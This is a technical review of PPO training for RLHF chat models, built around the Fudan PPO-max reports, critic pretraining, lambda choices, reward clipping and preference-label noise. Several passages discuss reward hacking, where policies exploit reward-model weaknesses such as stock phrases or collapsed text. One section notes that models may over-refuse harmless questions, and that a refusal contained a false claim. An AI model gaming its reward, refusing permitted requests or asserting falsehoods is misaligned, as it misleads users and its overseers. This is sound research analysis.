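This explanation seems incomplete. With $\lambda = 0.95$, an advantage mostly reflects about the next 20 tokens, so a steady rise in the predictions would bias nearly all tokens equally. A positive bias on early tokens also doesn't by itself make a response shorter. The comparison between ending and continuing gives a more direct reason.

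Yuan and colleagues' remedy is value pretraining, which is close to what the Fudan group had recommended. Yuan's team freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the critic to predict the rewards these responses receive, then starts PPO with the trained critic. In their experiments, the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. They interpret the fast phase as the critic learning the right range of values, and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens make a correct answer more likely.

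The slow phase seems to matter. The team compared models on AIME problems after 100 steps of PPO. Accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team suspects that the critic overfits after 100 pretraining steps, which would be a reason not to push its loss towards zero. But the evidence for a decline is weak, because with 32 attempts per problem, the models with 100 and 150 pretraining steps solved almost the same share, 63.3% and 63.6%.

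Developers can also build this preparation into PPO itself. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source training framework that freezes the policy in the initial learning stage, so that only the critic learns. The critic starts from the reward model and has a higher learning rate than the policy. In the paper's test with Llama 2 7B, the critic's rate was 18 times the policy's, compared with about three times in the Fudan ablations. The framework also keeps the policy and critic as separate networks, which takes more memory than merging them but lets the critic start from the reward model's weights.

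GPT-4 preferred the resulting PPO model to the SFT model on 63.5% of 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The test shows that the whole set-up works, but not how much the frozen phase contributed, since there was no run without it.

### What worked for short summaries

Huang and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model and trained the policy and critic together from the start, without a separate warm-up. They consider the reward model a good starting point and cite earlier work in which this initialization improved the policy's first updates and reduced drift.

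The team used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model both started from an SFT model trained on 116,722 human-written summaries. The team shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. PPO then trained the policy on a million sampled summaries, with a $\lambda$ of 0.95 and a KL weight of 0.05. To make the results easier to reproduce, the team used one learning rate for all three stages and repeated training with four random seeds.

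The team also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so the probability ratio in PPO would differ from 1 even before training had changed the policy.

Results improved with model size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. An imperfect starting critic evidently didn't prevent good results here, perhaps because the responses were short. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so every token was close to the final score, while the mathematics responses in the ByteDance experiments could run to thousands of tokens. Response lengths in the Fudan chat experiments fall somewhere in between, which fits the finding that critic pretraining steadied the start of training but wasn't necessary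 for convergence.

Two of the runs with 1 billion parameters went wrong, even though they started in the same way. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to write whole sentences without spaces. The reward after the KL penalty was higher in these runs than in the others, so PPO was optimizing its objective successfully. The reward model is a more likely cause than the critic. At this size, its preferences matched GPT-3.5's only about 40% of the time, compared with 77% for the largest reward model.

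### Choosing λ

The first Fudan report used a $\lambda$ of 0.9 and the second used 0.95. Both are common choices, but they leave the beginning of a long response heavily dependent on the critic. When the final score differs from the critic's last prediction, the difference reaches earlier tokens with a weight that shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ per position:

| Distance from the end | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
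|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 35% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 50 tokens | 0.5% | 8% | 61% | 100% |
| 300 tokens | almost 0% | almost 0% | 5% | 100% |

At either Fudan setting, the final score has practically no direct effect on the advantages of the opening tokens in a 300-token response. The policy can improve its openings only if the critic has learned to give good ones higher values. At $\lambda = 1$, the final score counts in full toward every token's advantage, but a good opening gets a low advantage if the policy happens to make a mistake 200 tokens later.

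The critic can suffer from the same decay. Many PPO programs compute its training target by adding the advantage to its old prediction. With $\lambda$ below 1, the target consists largely of the critic's own later predictions, so information about the final score is slow to reach earlier tokens. Yuan and colleagues therefore set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic, so that it learns from actual rewards, and keep a lower value for the policy to reduce noise. They argue that the critic's squared-error loss tolerates noise better than the policy's updates do.

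The loss formula in the first Fudan report already has this separation. It trains the critic on the full sum of later rewards, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, while the advantages use $\lambda = 0.9$. The report doesn't discuss the difference.

In the ByteDance experiments, the policy's setting had a large effect. All rows with a pre-trained critic use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic:

| Training method | AIME accuracy |
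|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, λ = 0.95 | 5.6% |
| Pre-trained critic, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| Pre-trained critic, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| Pre-trained critic, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| Pre-trained critic, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO, without a critic | 35.8% |

The jump from 5.6% reflects both pretraining and the critic's new setting. Yuan and colleagues write that removing either one lowered performance notably, but they give no figures for the run without pretraining, so the size of its contribution is unclear. The pre-trained rows are more informative to compare because they differ only in the policy's $\lambda$. Values slightly below 1 did best. The Fudan setting of 0.9 did noticeably worse than 0.95, at least for long reasoning.

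Yuan and colleagues also overstate their case when they argue mathematically that a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy's updates. Their derivation removes the critic's prediction before the token, but when $\lambda$ is below 1, later predictions remain in the formula and their errors still reach the policy. The shrinking responses are an example of this. Pretraining the critic helps because it reduces these errors.

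Two other studies got better results with $\lambda = 1$ than with $\lambda = 0.95$. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, but nearly matched it with $\lambda = 1$. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that with $\lambda = 1$ the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable.

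The state of the critic could explain why these results differ from the ByteDance ones. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the critic started from a base model with a random output layer, so its early predictions were meaningless. Setting $\lambda = 1$ keeps the critic's errors from biasing the policy. It also adds noise, but each policy update used 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 prompts, which averages out much of it. The Fudan ablations used 32 responses per update, so noise was a bigger concern and a lower $\lambda$ was more reasonable. But neither Fudan report compares the quality of chat models trained with different values of $\lambda$.

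### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The Fudan group claims that RLHF needs a fine-tuned policy. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained 18 months later by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. DeepSeek used no example dialogues, only a prompt template that asked for reasoning followed by an answer. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and fixed rules checked the answer and the format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

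R1-Zero used GRPO, so it had no critic that could go wrong. This is probably not the decisive difference, because Hu and colleagues succeeded with PPO and a critic. Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained from a Qwen2.5 base, scored 48.1% on the same test, compared with 47.0% for a model DeepSeek trained from the same base.

Model size is not a sufficient explanation either. R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion parameters, almost 100 times as many as the Fudan policy, but the Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe also improved a model with only 0.5 billion.

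The base model's pre-training data may matter more. Guo and colleagues report that theirs contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Their base model had therefore been trained on plenty of worked solutions and chatbot answers before reinforcement learning began. The Fudan base model was presumably OpenChineseLLaMA, which derives from the first Llama. Meta released Llama only three months after ChatGPT, so Llama's training data can have contained few chatbot answers of this kind.

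The reward is another important difference. A program that checks a mathematical answer works equally well on text from any model, but a learned reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those in its training comparisons. An untuned model may write something quite different. In Huang and colleagues' example, a base model asked to summarize a Reddit post began to answer it instead, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The reward model scored this text −6.7 and the SFT model's summary −3.4.

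That response also never ended. The reward model in this study was trained to score only complete responses, so its score for an unfinished one was meaningless. During PPO, the team replaced such scores with a fixed −1. SFT normally teaches a model when to stop, but a common programming shortcut uses the same token to mark the end of a response and to fill unused space in a batch. The training code then ignores both uses, and the model never learns to end its responses.

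Reinforcement learning also needs occasional successes to reinforce. R1-Zero's base model already solved some AIME problems, and Hu and colleagues removed training problems that a model never solved. With their prompt template, even the untuned base model was likely to use the requested format, and training with a reward only for correctness soon made it do so consistently. A chat model has to meet vaguer requirements at the same time, such as answering the question, keeping to the user's language, stopping in time and declining harmful requests.

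R1-Zero was in fact much weaker at chat than at mathematics. DeepSeek tested it alongside an early version of R1, made by fine-tuning on thousands of example conversations, and the final R1, which went through further rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning:

| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1, after SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |
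| Chat quality (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |

A modest amount of SFT improved chat more than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. R1-Zero's responses were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, perhaps a mild form of the language damage that the Fudan team saw. When DeepSeek later trained R1 on learned rewards for general chat, it started from a fine-tuned model. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

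These results show that SFT isn't necessary for reinforcement learning in general, but they are compatible with the Fudan finding for chat. None of these teams trained a modern base model with a learned reward model alone, so it is unclear whether the Fudan attempt failed mainly because of its base model or its reward.

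## What is in PPO-max, and how good were the models it trained?

PPO-max combines the settings that worked best in the Fudan team's ablations into one procedure. The models it trained handled harmful requests far better than the SFT models they started from, and their answers to ordinary requests were somewhat more helpful. But Zheng and colleagues compared them only with SFT models and ChatGPT, not with models trained by plainer versions of PPO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the recipe and how much from RLHF in general.

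### The recipe in order

The first report describes PPO-max in one paragraph. In the order in which a program would carry them out, the steps are:

1. Start the critic as a copy of the reward model and train it alone, with the policy frozen.
2. Have the policy respond to a batch of prompts and store the responses in a small buffer.
3. Score each response with the reward model. Subtract the running mean of past scores, divide by their running standard deviation and clip the result.
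4. Subtract a KL penalty at every token.
5. Compute advantages with GAE.
6. Update the policy on the PPO objective plus a pre-training loss, which rewards it for predicting ordinary text.
7. Update the critic with a clipped value loss.
8. In both updates, scale the gradient down if it is too large.
9. Empty the buffer and go back to step 2.

The paragraph contains no numbers and doesn't mention advantage normalization or PPO's ratio clip. The ablations used a KL weight of 0.05 and a $\lambda$ of 0.9, but the team gives no clipping bound, gradient limit, buffer size or pre-training weight for PPO-max and refers readers to the code for details.

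The blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Why High RM Scores Don't Guarantee Better LLMs*, quotes some of the relevant lines of code. The KL penalty matches the formula in the report. Reward normalization, reward clipping, advantage normalization, advantage clipping, value-loss clipping and ratio clipping are six separate options, so the same program can run PPO-max, something close to vanilla PPO, or the mixtures that the team advises against. An entropy bonus is also available, although the team recommends the KL penalty instead. Without that bonus, the program minimizes

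$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{policy}} + c_v\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{critic}} + c_{\mathrm{ptx}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ptx}},$$

where the last term is the pre-training loss and $c_v$ and $c_{\mathrm{ptx}}$ are adjustable weights.

Pre-training the critic is the hardest step to reproduce from the report. Zheng and colleagues write that they optimized "only the reward model" until the value-prediction loss approached zero. They must mean the critic, since training the reward model would change the scores that the critic has to predict. They don't specify how many responses or training steps this took. In March 2024, a user asked how to carry out this step on OpenLMLab's *Issues* page, where the question is listed as open. Baobao Algorithm Notes describes critic pre-training as a replacement for starting the critic from the reward model, but PPO-max does both.

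### One response worked through

For example, suppose the reward model gives a four-token response a raw score of 4.0, and past scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The normalized score is (4.0 − 1.0) / 1.5 = 2.0. If the clipping bound is 0.8, the score is clipped to 0.8.

The KL penalty comes next. At a weight of 0.05, a token with a log-ratio of 0.2 between policy and reference model receives −0.05 × 0.2 = −0.01. The last token also receives the clipped score. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the numbers are:

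| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reward | −0.010 | −0.020 | 0.005 | 0.785 |
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One-token surprise | 0.090 | −0.020 | 0.105 | 0.185 |
| Advantage | 0.292 | 0.224 | 0.272 | 0.185 |
| Critic's target | 0.760 | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.785 |

The advantages are easiest to compute from the last token backward. The last token's advantage is 0.785 − 0.6 = 0.185. The third token's is its own surprise of 0.105 plus 0.9 × 0.185, which comes to 0.272, and the first two are computed the same way. All four advantages are positive because the response did better than the critic predicted, so PPO will make all four tokens more likely. The critic's target at each token is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, so its predictions will rise too.

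Any raw score of 2.2 or more would have produced the same table. If scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of responses lie above that limit, and their rewards differ only in the KL penalty. Among these responses, PPO-max therefore favours those that the SFT model would have been more likely to write, which seems sensible when very high scores are suspect.

This depends on the order of the steps. If the program subtracted the KL penalty first, the score would be 4.0 − 0.04 = 3.96, which normalizes to 1.97 and is still clipped to 0.8, so the penalty would have no effect. Normalizing first also gives the KL weight a consistent meaning across reward models, because the penalty is subtracted from rewards measured in standard deviations rather than in a particular model's units.

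The clip and the penalty together also limit how far drifting can pay off. With a clipping bound of $\delta$, a policy's average reward before the penalty can't exceed $\delta$. The SFT model's average can't be lower than $-\delta$, and it pays no penalty. With a KL weight of $\eta$, a policy can therefore only do better than the SFT model on this objective if

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{2\delta}{\eta}.$$

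For the values in the example, the limit is 1.6 / 0.05 = 32 per response. It holds no matter how high the raw scores go or how the running mean moves. Neither the clip nor the penalty alone guarantees such a limit. A limit of 32 still leaves room for reward hacking, because the ten-token stock phrase from the earlier KL example has a divergence of only about 23.

The running mean makes values harder for the critic to learn. If the policy improves until the mean reaches 3.0, the response that scored 4.0 gets a normalized reward of (4.0 − 3.0) / 1.5 = 0.67 instead of 0.8, so the critic has to keep relearning the value of text it has already seen. This is probably harmless if the mean changes slowly, but fast changes in reward would make the critic's predictions out of date.

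### The pre-training loss, gradient clipping and the buffer

PPO on chat prompts can make a model worse at other things, a cost known as the alignment tax. To reduce it, PPO-max borrows a technique from InstructGPT. Alongside the chat responses, the policy trains on ordinary text from pre-training. The combined objective, which training maximizes, is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{ptx}}(\theta) = \mathcal{J}(\theta) + \lambda_{\mathrm{ptx}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

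where $z$ is a passage of pre-training text and $\lambda_{\mathrm{ptx}}$ sets the weight of the added term, which has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in GAE.

The KL penalty doesn't do the same job, because it only compares the policy with the SFT model on responses to the training prompts. If PPO damages what the model knows about, say, accounting, and none of the 28,000 prompts concern accounting, the KL penalty may hardly change. Pre-training text covers many more subjects, so it can counteract such damage, but giving it a large weight would pull the policy towards continuing documents and away from answering questions. The team doesn't specify which pre-training text it used.

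Gradient clipping protects against a single unusual batch. A gradient $g$ has one component for every weight in the network. If its length exceeds a limit $c$, the program shortens it:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\Big).$$

Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 5 to a fifth of its size but keeps its direction. This is gentler than clipping rewards, which can erase the difference between two responses. In an appendix, the team compared several limits and could hardly tell the training curves apart. PPO-max clips gradients by default, but the team considers this a minor ingredient.

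The code sums the policy and critic losses. If it also clips their gradients together, a large error in the critic shrinks the policy's update. For example, if the critic's gradient has length 4 and the policy's has length 3, the combined length is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$. A limit of 1 then reduces the policy's part to 0.6, whereas clipping it separately would reduce it to 1. This might be useful, since a policy should make smaller updates while its critic is wrong.

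With the small buffer, the policy makes fewer updates before it generates new responses, so it trains on responses from a more recent version of itself. However, this uses the hardware less efficiently, because generating text in small batches is slow.

### A run of 10,000 steps

The team trained one model with PPO-max for 10,000 steps and reports that optimization stayed stable throughout. This is the most direct evidence for the recipe, because some milder constraints had kept training stable only for a limited time.

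The length of the run depends on what the team counted as a step. If the run used the same batch sizes and 28,000 prompts as the ablations, 10,000 sampling batches would be about 46 passes through the prompts, and 10,000 updates would be about 11. Either is long for RLHF and gives the policy plenty of time to exploit any weaknesses in the reward model.

The team shows training curves for this run but doesn't report human ratings at different steps, so the model could have stopped improving early or slowly gotten worse. Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model showed that quality can decline smoothly, without visible instability. The team also doesn't say which checkpoint it used for the evaluations below.

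### Ratings against the SFT models

For the main evaluation, Zheng and colleagues applied PPO-max to an English SFT model based on Llama and a Chinese one based on OpenChineseLLaMA. Each model wrote one response to every test prompt, and none of the prompts had appeared in training. Annotators then chose between the PPO-max model's response and the SFT model's, or declared a tie. For English, the results were:

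| Test prompts | Preferred PPO-max | Preferred SFT | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 30% | 26% |

Annotators also preferred the Chinese PPO-max model on both kinds of prompt. The team writes that people strongly preferred the PPO-max models on all types of question, but it also calls the English model's improvement in helpfulness slight, which is more accurate.

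The team doesn't state the number of test prompts, which matters for the helpfulness result. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between wins and losses would be about 8.5 percentage points, so the 14-point lead could easily be partly due to chance. The lead would reach twice the standard error at about 150 prompts. The 57-point harmlessness lead would be convincing even with far fewer prompts.

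GPT-4 judged the same comparison and broadly agreed with the annotators, though it declared more ties. It also found a large advantage for PPO-max on harmlessness. It rated the improvement in helpfulness as greater than people did, and 机器之心 highlights a significant gain on the Chinese helpfulness prompts in GPT-4's evaluation. This pattern would make sense if the PPO-max models wrote longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to favour.

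### Did the answers just get longer?

The team did not report the average response length or compare responses of similar length. It allowed up to 2,048 tokens per response, so the models could write much longer responses.

The published examples suggest that they did. The report has two English helpfulness prompts with answers from both models. When asked how life originated, the SFT model wrote about 130 words and the PPO-max model about 200. When asked to interpret a line about time and love, they wrote about 110 and 245 words respectively, and the PPO-max answer included four numbered points that largely repeat one another.

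The PPO-max model also seems to have come to favour numbered lists. The report and the announcement together contain seven English prompts with both models' answers. The SFT model used a numbered list in three of its answers, all to harmful requests that it fulfilled. The PPO-max model used a numbered list in six of its answers and introduced every list with "Here are". The team picked these seven examples by hand, so they can't establish how common this was, but putting nearly every answer into the same kind of list looks like a mild form of the pattern collapse that PPO-max was meant to prevent.

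The size of the helpfulness gain doesn't rule out length as the only cause either. Counting each tie as half a win, the English PPO-max model won 57% of the helpfulness comparisons. The policies that Singhal and colleagues trained with a length-only reward won 56% to 64% of their comparisons with the SFT model, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because the models, prompts and judges were different.

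The harmlessness gain is much harder to explain by length. When asked for ideas for scamming old people, the SFT model outlined a fake charity, while the PPO-max model refused. Both answers were long, and people would prefer the refusal mostly for reasons other than length.

Some of the other examples show real improvements. When a user suggested that depression is just a temporary bad mood, the Chinese SFT model agreed, while the PPO-max model corrected this and described symptoms that call for a doctor. In another example from 机器之心, a user says she shines more when she goes out with a certain woman. The SFT model called this a good idea and gave advice on clothes. The PPO-max model replied that nobody needs to go out with other people just to look better beside them. The team cites such cases as evidence that its models often understand the deeper meaning of a query, but it didn't measure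 this separately.

The team sampled from all its models with a temperature of 0.8 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty makes both models' answers more readable, but it can also hide a tendency to repeat phrases, one of the faults that PPO tends to produce.

### Harmlessness has its own blind spots

A model can raise its harmlessness score by refusing more often. The improvement in helpfulness shows that the PPO-max model didn't start refusing everything. However, the team didn't test it on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and a model that refuses too readily would fail mainly on these.

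A refusal can also contain false statements. When asked how to steal a wallet from a back pocket unnoticed, the SFT model gave a short warning and then instructions. The PPO-max model refused and gave tips for protecting a wallet, but it also falsely claimed that a wallet can't be taken this way without the owner's knowledge. Annotators would reasonably prefer this answer on harmlessness, but it is confidently inaccurate, and the team had found that its English reward model favoured such answers.

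### How close did the models come to ChatGPT?

The team also compared its models with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the responses, and all the prompts tested harmlessness.

| Share of comparisons lost to ChatGPT | SFT model | PPO-max model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 24% |
| Chinese | 37% | 29% |

PPO-max nearly halved how often the English model lost. It reduced the Chinese model's losses by about a fifth, even though the Chinese reward model agreed with its annotators more often than the English one did. The Chinese SFT model lost less often to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

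The PPO-max model can lose to ChatGPT less often without winning more often, because a loss can become a tie. This happens, for example, if ChatGPT politely refuses a harmful request and the PPO-max model has learned to do the same. The change is an improvement, but it shows only that the model matches ChatGPT on that prompt.

In the introduction to the first report, the team claims alignment performance "comparable" to ChatGPT's, but in the evaluation section they write that the PPO-max models still lag behind it. The second statement fits the evidence better, since the team did not compare the models with ChatGPT on helpfulness, where a 7-billion-parameter model would probably have been much less competitive. The introduction also mentions an evaluation of 13-billion-parameter models, but the evaluation section attributes no results to a model of that size.

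### What happened to the models' knowledge

To check for an alignment tax, the team tested the Chinese models on C-Eval, which has about 13,000 multiple-choice questions across 52 subjects and four difficulty levels. The models saw a few solved examples before each question. Scores fell after PPO, and adding the pre-training loss made the drop smaller.

The drop could mean that the policy lost knowledge, or it could come from the test's format. A multiple-choice question with solved examples calls for a single letter. PPO had trained the model to give full conversational answers, so it might have become less likely to produce the right letter even if it retained the relevant knowledge. Pre-training text would help in either case, because it maintains both the model's knowledge and its ability to continue a pattern. The team did not run a test to separate the two explanations, and it tested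 only the Chinese model.

The chart of these results has separate bars for the SFT model, PPO-max and "PPO-ptx", the team's name for PPO with the pre-training loss, but the written recipe for PPO-max already includes that loss. Most likely, the team trained its PPO-max models without the loss and added it to the recipe after seeing that it helped. If so, the human raters judged PPO-max models trained without the loss, and nobody rated the chat quality of a model trained with the full recipe. The two versions might instead differ in the weight of the loss, but the team mentions no such difference.

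### The missing baseline

An evaluation of PPO-max should include a vanilla PPO model stopped at its best point before it collapsed. The team could have done this, since it tracked vanilla PPO's win rate against the SFT model during training.

If such a model had received similar ratings, PPO-max would still be useful, because developers wouldn't have to search for the right checkpoint. But saying that PPO-max is more convenient and reliable is a weaker claim than saying it produces better chat models.

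It would also help to remove one ingredient of PPO-max at a time. Most of the ablations added one change to vanilla PPO, which shows whether the change helps when nothing else restrains the policy, but not whether it is still needed once the others are in place. Value clipping, for instance, might be redundant in a run with a well-trained critic and clipped rewards. The initialization experiments were an exception, since they started from PPO-max.

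### What other teams kept

Later PPO recipes for chat models share several features with PPO-max, although they differ on how to normalize:

| | PPO-max | Hu and colleagues | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's starting weights | Reward model | Reward model | Reward model |
| Critic trains first | Yes | Yes | Not part of the listed recipe |
| Reward normalization | Yes, with clipping | Yes | No |
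| Advantage normalization | Not part of the written recipe | Yes, across all GPUs | Yes, within each batch |
| KL penalty | Yes, 0.05 in the ablations | Yes | Yes, 0.05 or 0.0325 |

The recipe in Hu and colleagues' OpenRLHF framework is the closest to PPO-max. It also includes a pre-training loss, whose weight depends on the size of the policy loss. But it normalizes both rewards and advantages, and keeps the learning-rate warm-up that Zheng and colleagues suggested replacing with critic pre-training.

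*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a study of how to learn from preference data, is more of a challenge to the recipe. Its PPO runs used raw rewards, and training was quite robust to the very different output ranges of reward models from different settings. This is probably because the advantages were normalized, which cancels any constant factor in the rewards. A program that already normalizes advantages may therefore gain little from normalizing rewards as well.

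The two approaches still differ in the KL penalty, because with raw rewards, how strict a given KL weight is depends on the reward model's scale. The same study found that training with 70-billion-parameter reward models benefited from a lower weight, 0.0325, while training with smaller ones did not. The larger models' scores may have had a different range, or they may have been accurate enough for the policy to move further from its starting point. Normalizing the rewards would rule out the first explanation, making the weight easier to interpret.

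Huang and colleagues left out even more. They only shifted the rewards by a constant, and they skipped the separate critic training. Their larger models still did well, though the task was writing short summaries, which is easier than open-ended chat.

All these recipes include a KL penalty and initialize the critic from the reward model. Their agreement is only weak support for the Fudan report, because later teams could have taken much of this approach from OpenAI's earlier work on summarization and InstructGPT.

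The least favourable evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who clipped rewards using running statistics and saw training collapse completely. They did not test PPO-max as a whole, and their clip differed from PPO-max's by leaving rewards in their original units, so the permitted range grew whenever the scores became more spread out. PPO-max keeps the range fixed at $2\delta$, which limits profitable drift to $2\delta/\eta$. Even so, their result is a reason not to rely on the clip if the KL weight is small.

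Other researchers could fill one of the gaps in the evaluation without any training, because the English SFT and PPO-max models are both public. Anyone with the original Llama weights can generate answers with both and compare those of similar length. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an Apache 2.0 licence for the code, which permits commercial use. The models are under the stricter AGPL 3.0, and the data licence excludes commercial use. The code is dated, as *MOSS-RLHF* recommends Python 3.8 and PyTorch 1.13.1, so developers who want PPO-max would probably find it easier to turn on the same options in a maintained framework such as OpenRLHF.

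## How did the second report find wrong preference labels?

PPO-max limits how far a policy can exploit errors in the reward model, but it doesn't remove those errors. In the second report, Wang and colleagues looked at one source of them, wrong labels in the human comparisons. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that, in about a quarter of the pairs, the models on average gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected. Most of the labels that disagree most strongly with the scores seem to be wrong. But the method can't separate mistakes from near ties and minority preferences across the whole quarter, and a later audit suggests that fewer than a quarter of the labels are wrong.

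### Why people disagree about a pair

The team first cites two agreement rates as evidence that preference data is noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6%. Two people choosing at random would agree on half.

The companies that measured these rates read them more cautiously. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because its reward model did several points worse there than on the full test set. Anthropic had selected workers for their writing rather than their labels, and let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. In its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*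 (2022), OpenAI called its rate "quite high" for such a complex task. Labellers who had produced none of the training data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, while researchers in earlier work on summaries had agreed only 73% of the time.

An agreement rate also doesn't reveal why people disagree. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it with probability $e$. Two annotators then agree with probability

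$$(1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

which is 63% when $e$ is about 0.25. A quarter of the labels would be wrong. But the rate would also be 63% if 26% of pairs were obvious and the rest were ties that people settled by tossing a coin, and then no label would be wrong. It would be the same again if, on every pair, a quarter of people sincerely preferred the other response.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-annotated part of HH-RLHF and found examples of all three. One label was plainly wrong. A user asks what to do on a date besides board games, and the chosen response is still about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. In another pair, both responses give advice on robbing a neighbour's house, and the original workers had no way to reject both. In a third, a user wants software that reads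 books aloud. The chosen response asks about the user's needs and the rejected one names a product, so the better answer depends on whether the user values precision or speed.

Mistakes accounted for only 2% of the pairs on which the re-annotators agreed least, while subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds accounted for 94%. The share of mistakes among all labels could be higher. Re-annotators should mostly agree that the label on a clearly mislabelled pair is wrong, so few such pairs would end up in the low-agreement group.

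### Ten reward models and their average gap

Anthropic had asked its workers how strongly they preferred a response, but used the answers only to drop the weakest preferences. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength from reward models instead. They trained ten models based on Llama 2 7B on the same HH-RLHF comparisons, about 150,000 pairs, and changed only the order of the data. For pair $i$, model $m$ gives the gap

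$$d_{i,m} = r_m(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_m(x_i, y_{r,i}),$$

which is positive if the chosen response scores higher. Both responses answer the same prompt, so any prompt-specific offset cancels. The preference strength is the average gap, and the standard deviation measures how much the ten models differ:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i)^2}.$$

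The report gives three examples. The last row below converts the average gap into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula.

| | Tips for studying | Running routine | A singer's home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | "That's a tough one." | Asks what kind of running | Refuses |
| Rejected response | A paragraph of study advice | Asks what kind of program | Gives an address |
| Preference strength | −5.86 | 0.0027 | 9.16 |
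| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Predicted chance of the human choice | 0.3% | 50.1% | 99.99% |

The team classifies each of these pairs as incorrect, ambiguous or strong. The study question shows the method at its best, because few people would prefer a remark about the question to an answer.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average gap. The team considers this significant because the models had trained on these labels, and each training step on a pair pushes its gap up. But the figure depends partly on when training stopped, and each model went through the data only once. The team shows in an appendix that accuracy on the training pairs keeps rising in later epochs while validation accuracy doesn't, so with longer training the models would have memorized many of the suspect labels and the share would have shrunk.

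The share is also a training error rate, and it includes the models' own errors. The Bradley–Terry model predicts some negative gaps even when every label is correct. If one response scores 1 point more than another, people should still choose the lower-scoring one 27% of the time. Each such choice gives the pair a gap of −1, although the reward model has predicted people's behaviour correctly. A gap of −5.86 is much stronger evidence of a wrong label, because the model predicts such a choice only about once in 350 cases.

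### Why the deviation is U-shaped

The team sorted the pairs by preference strength and divided them into 20 groups. The standard deviation was flat in the middle and rose at both ends. According to the team, very strong preferences and serious errors both make the models less likely to agree.

This is misleading, because the models can all agree on which response is better and still differ on the size of the gap. Among ten numbers, none can be more than three standard deviations from the average. Every model's gap for the study question must therefore be below −3.6, so all ten scored the rejected response higher. For the running routine, the standard deviation is only 0.22, but the average is so close to zero that the models must have split on which response was better.

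A U-shape would appear even if the models differed only in the spread of their scores. If one model's scores are 10% more spread out than another's, their gaps differ by 1 point on a pair with a gap of 10, and by 0.01 on a pair with a gap of 0.1. The deviation is therefore a poor way to find doubtful labels, and the remedies the team later tested rely on the average.

### Comparing the labels with GPT-4's

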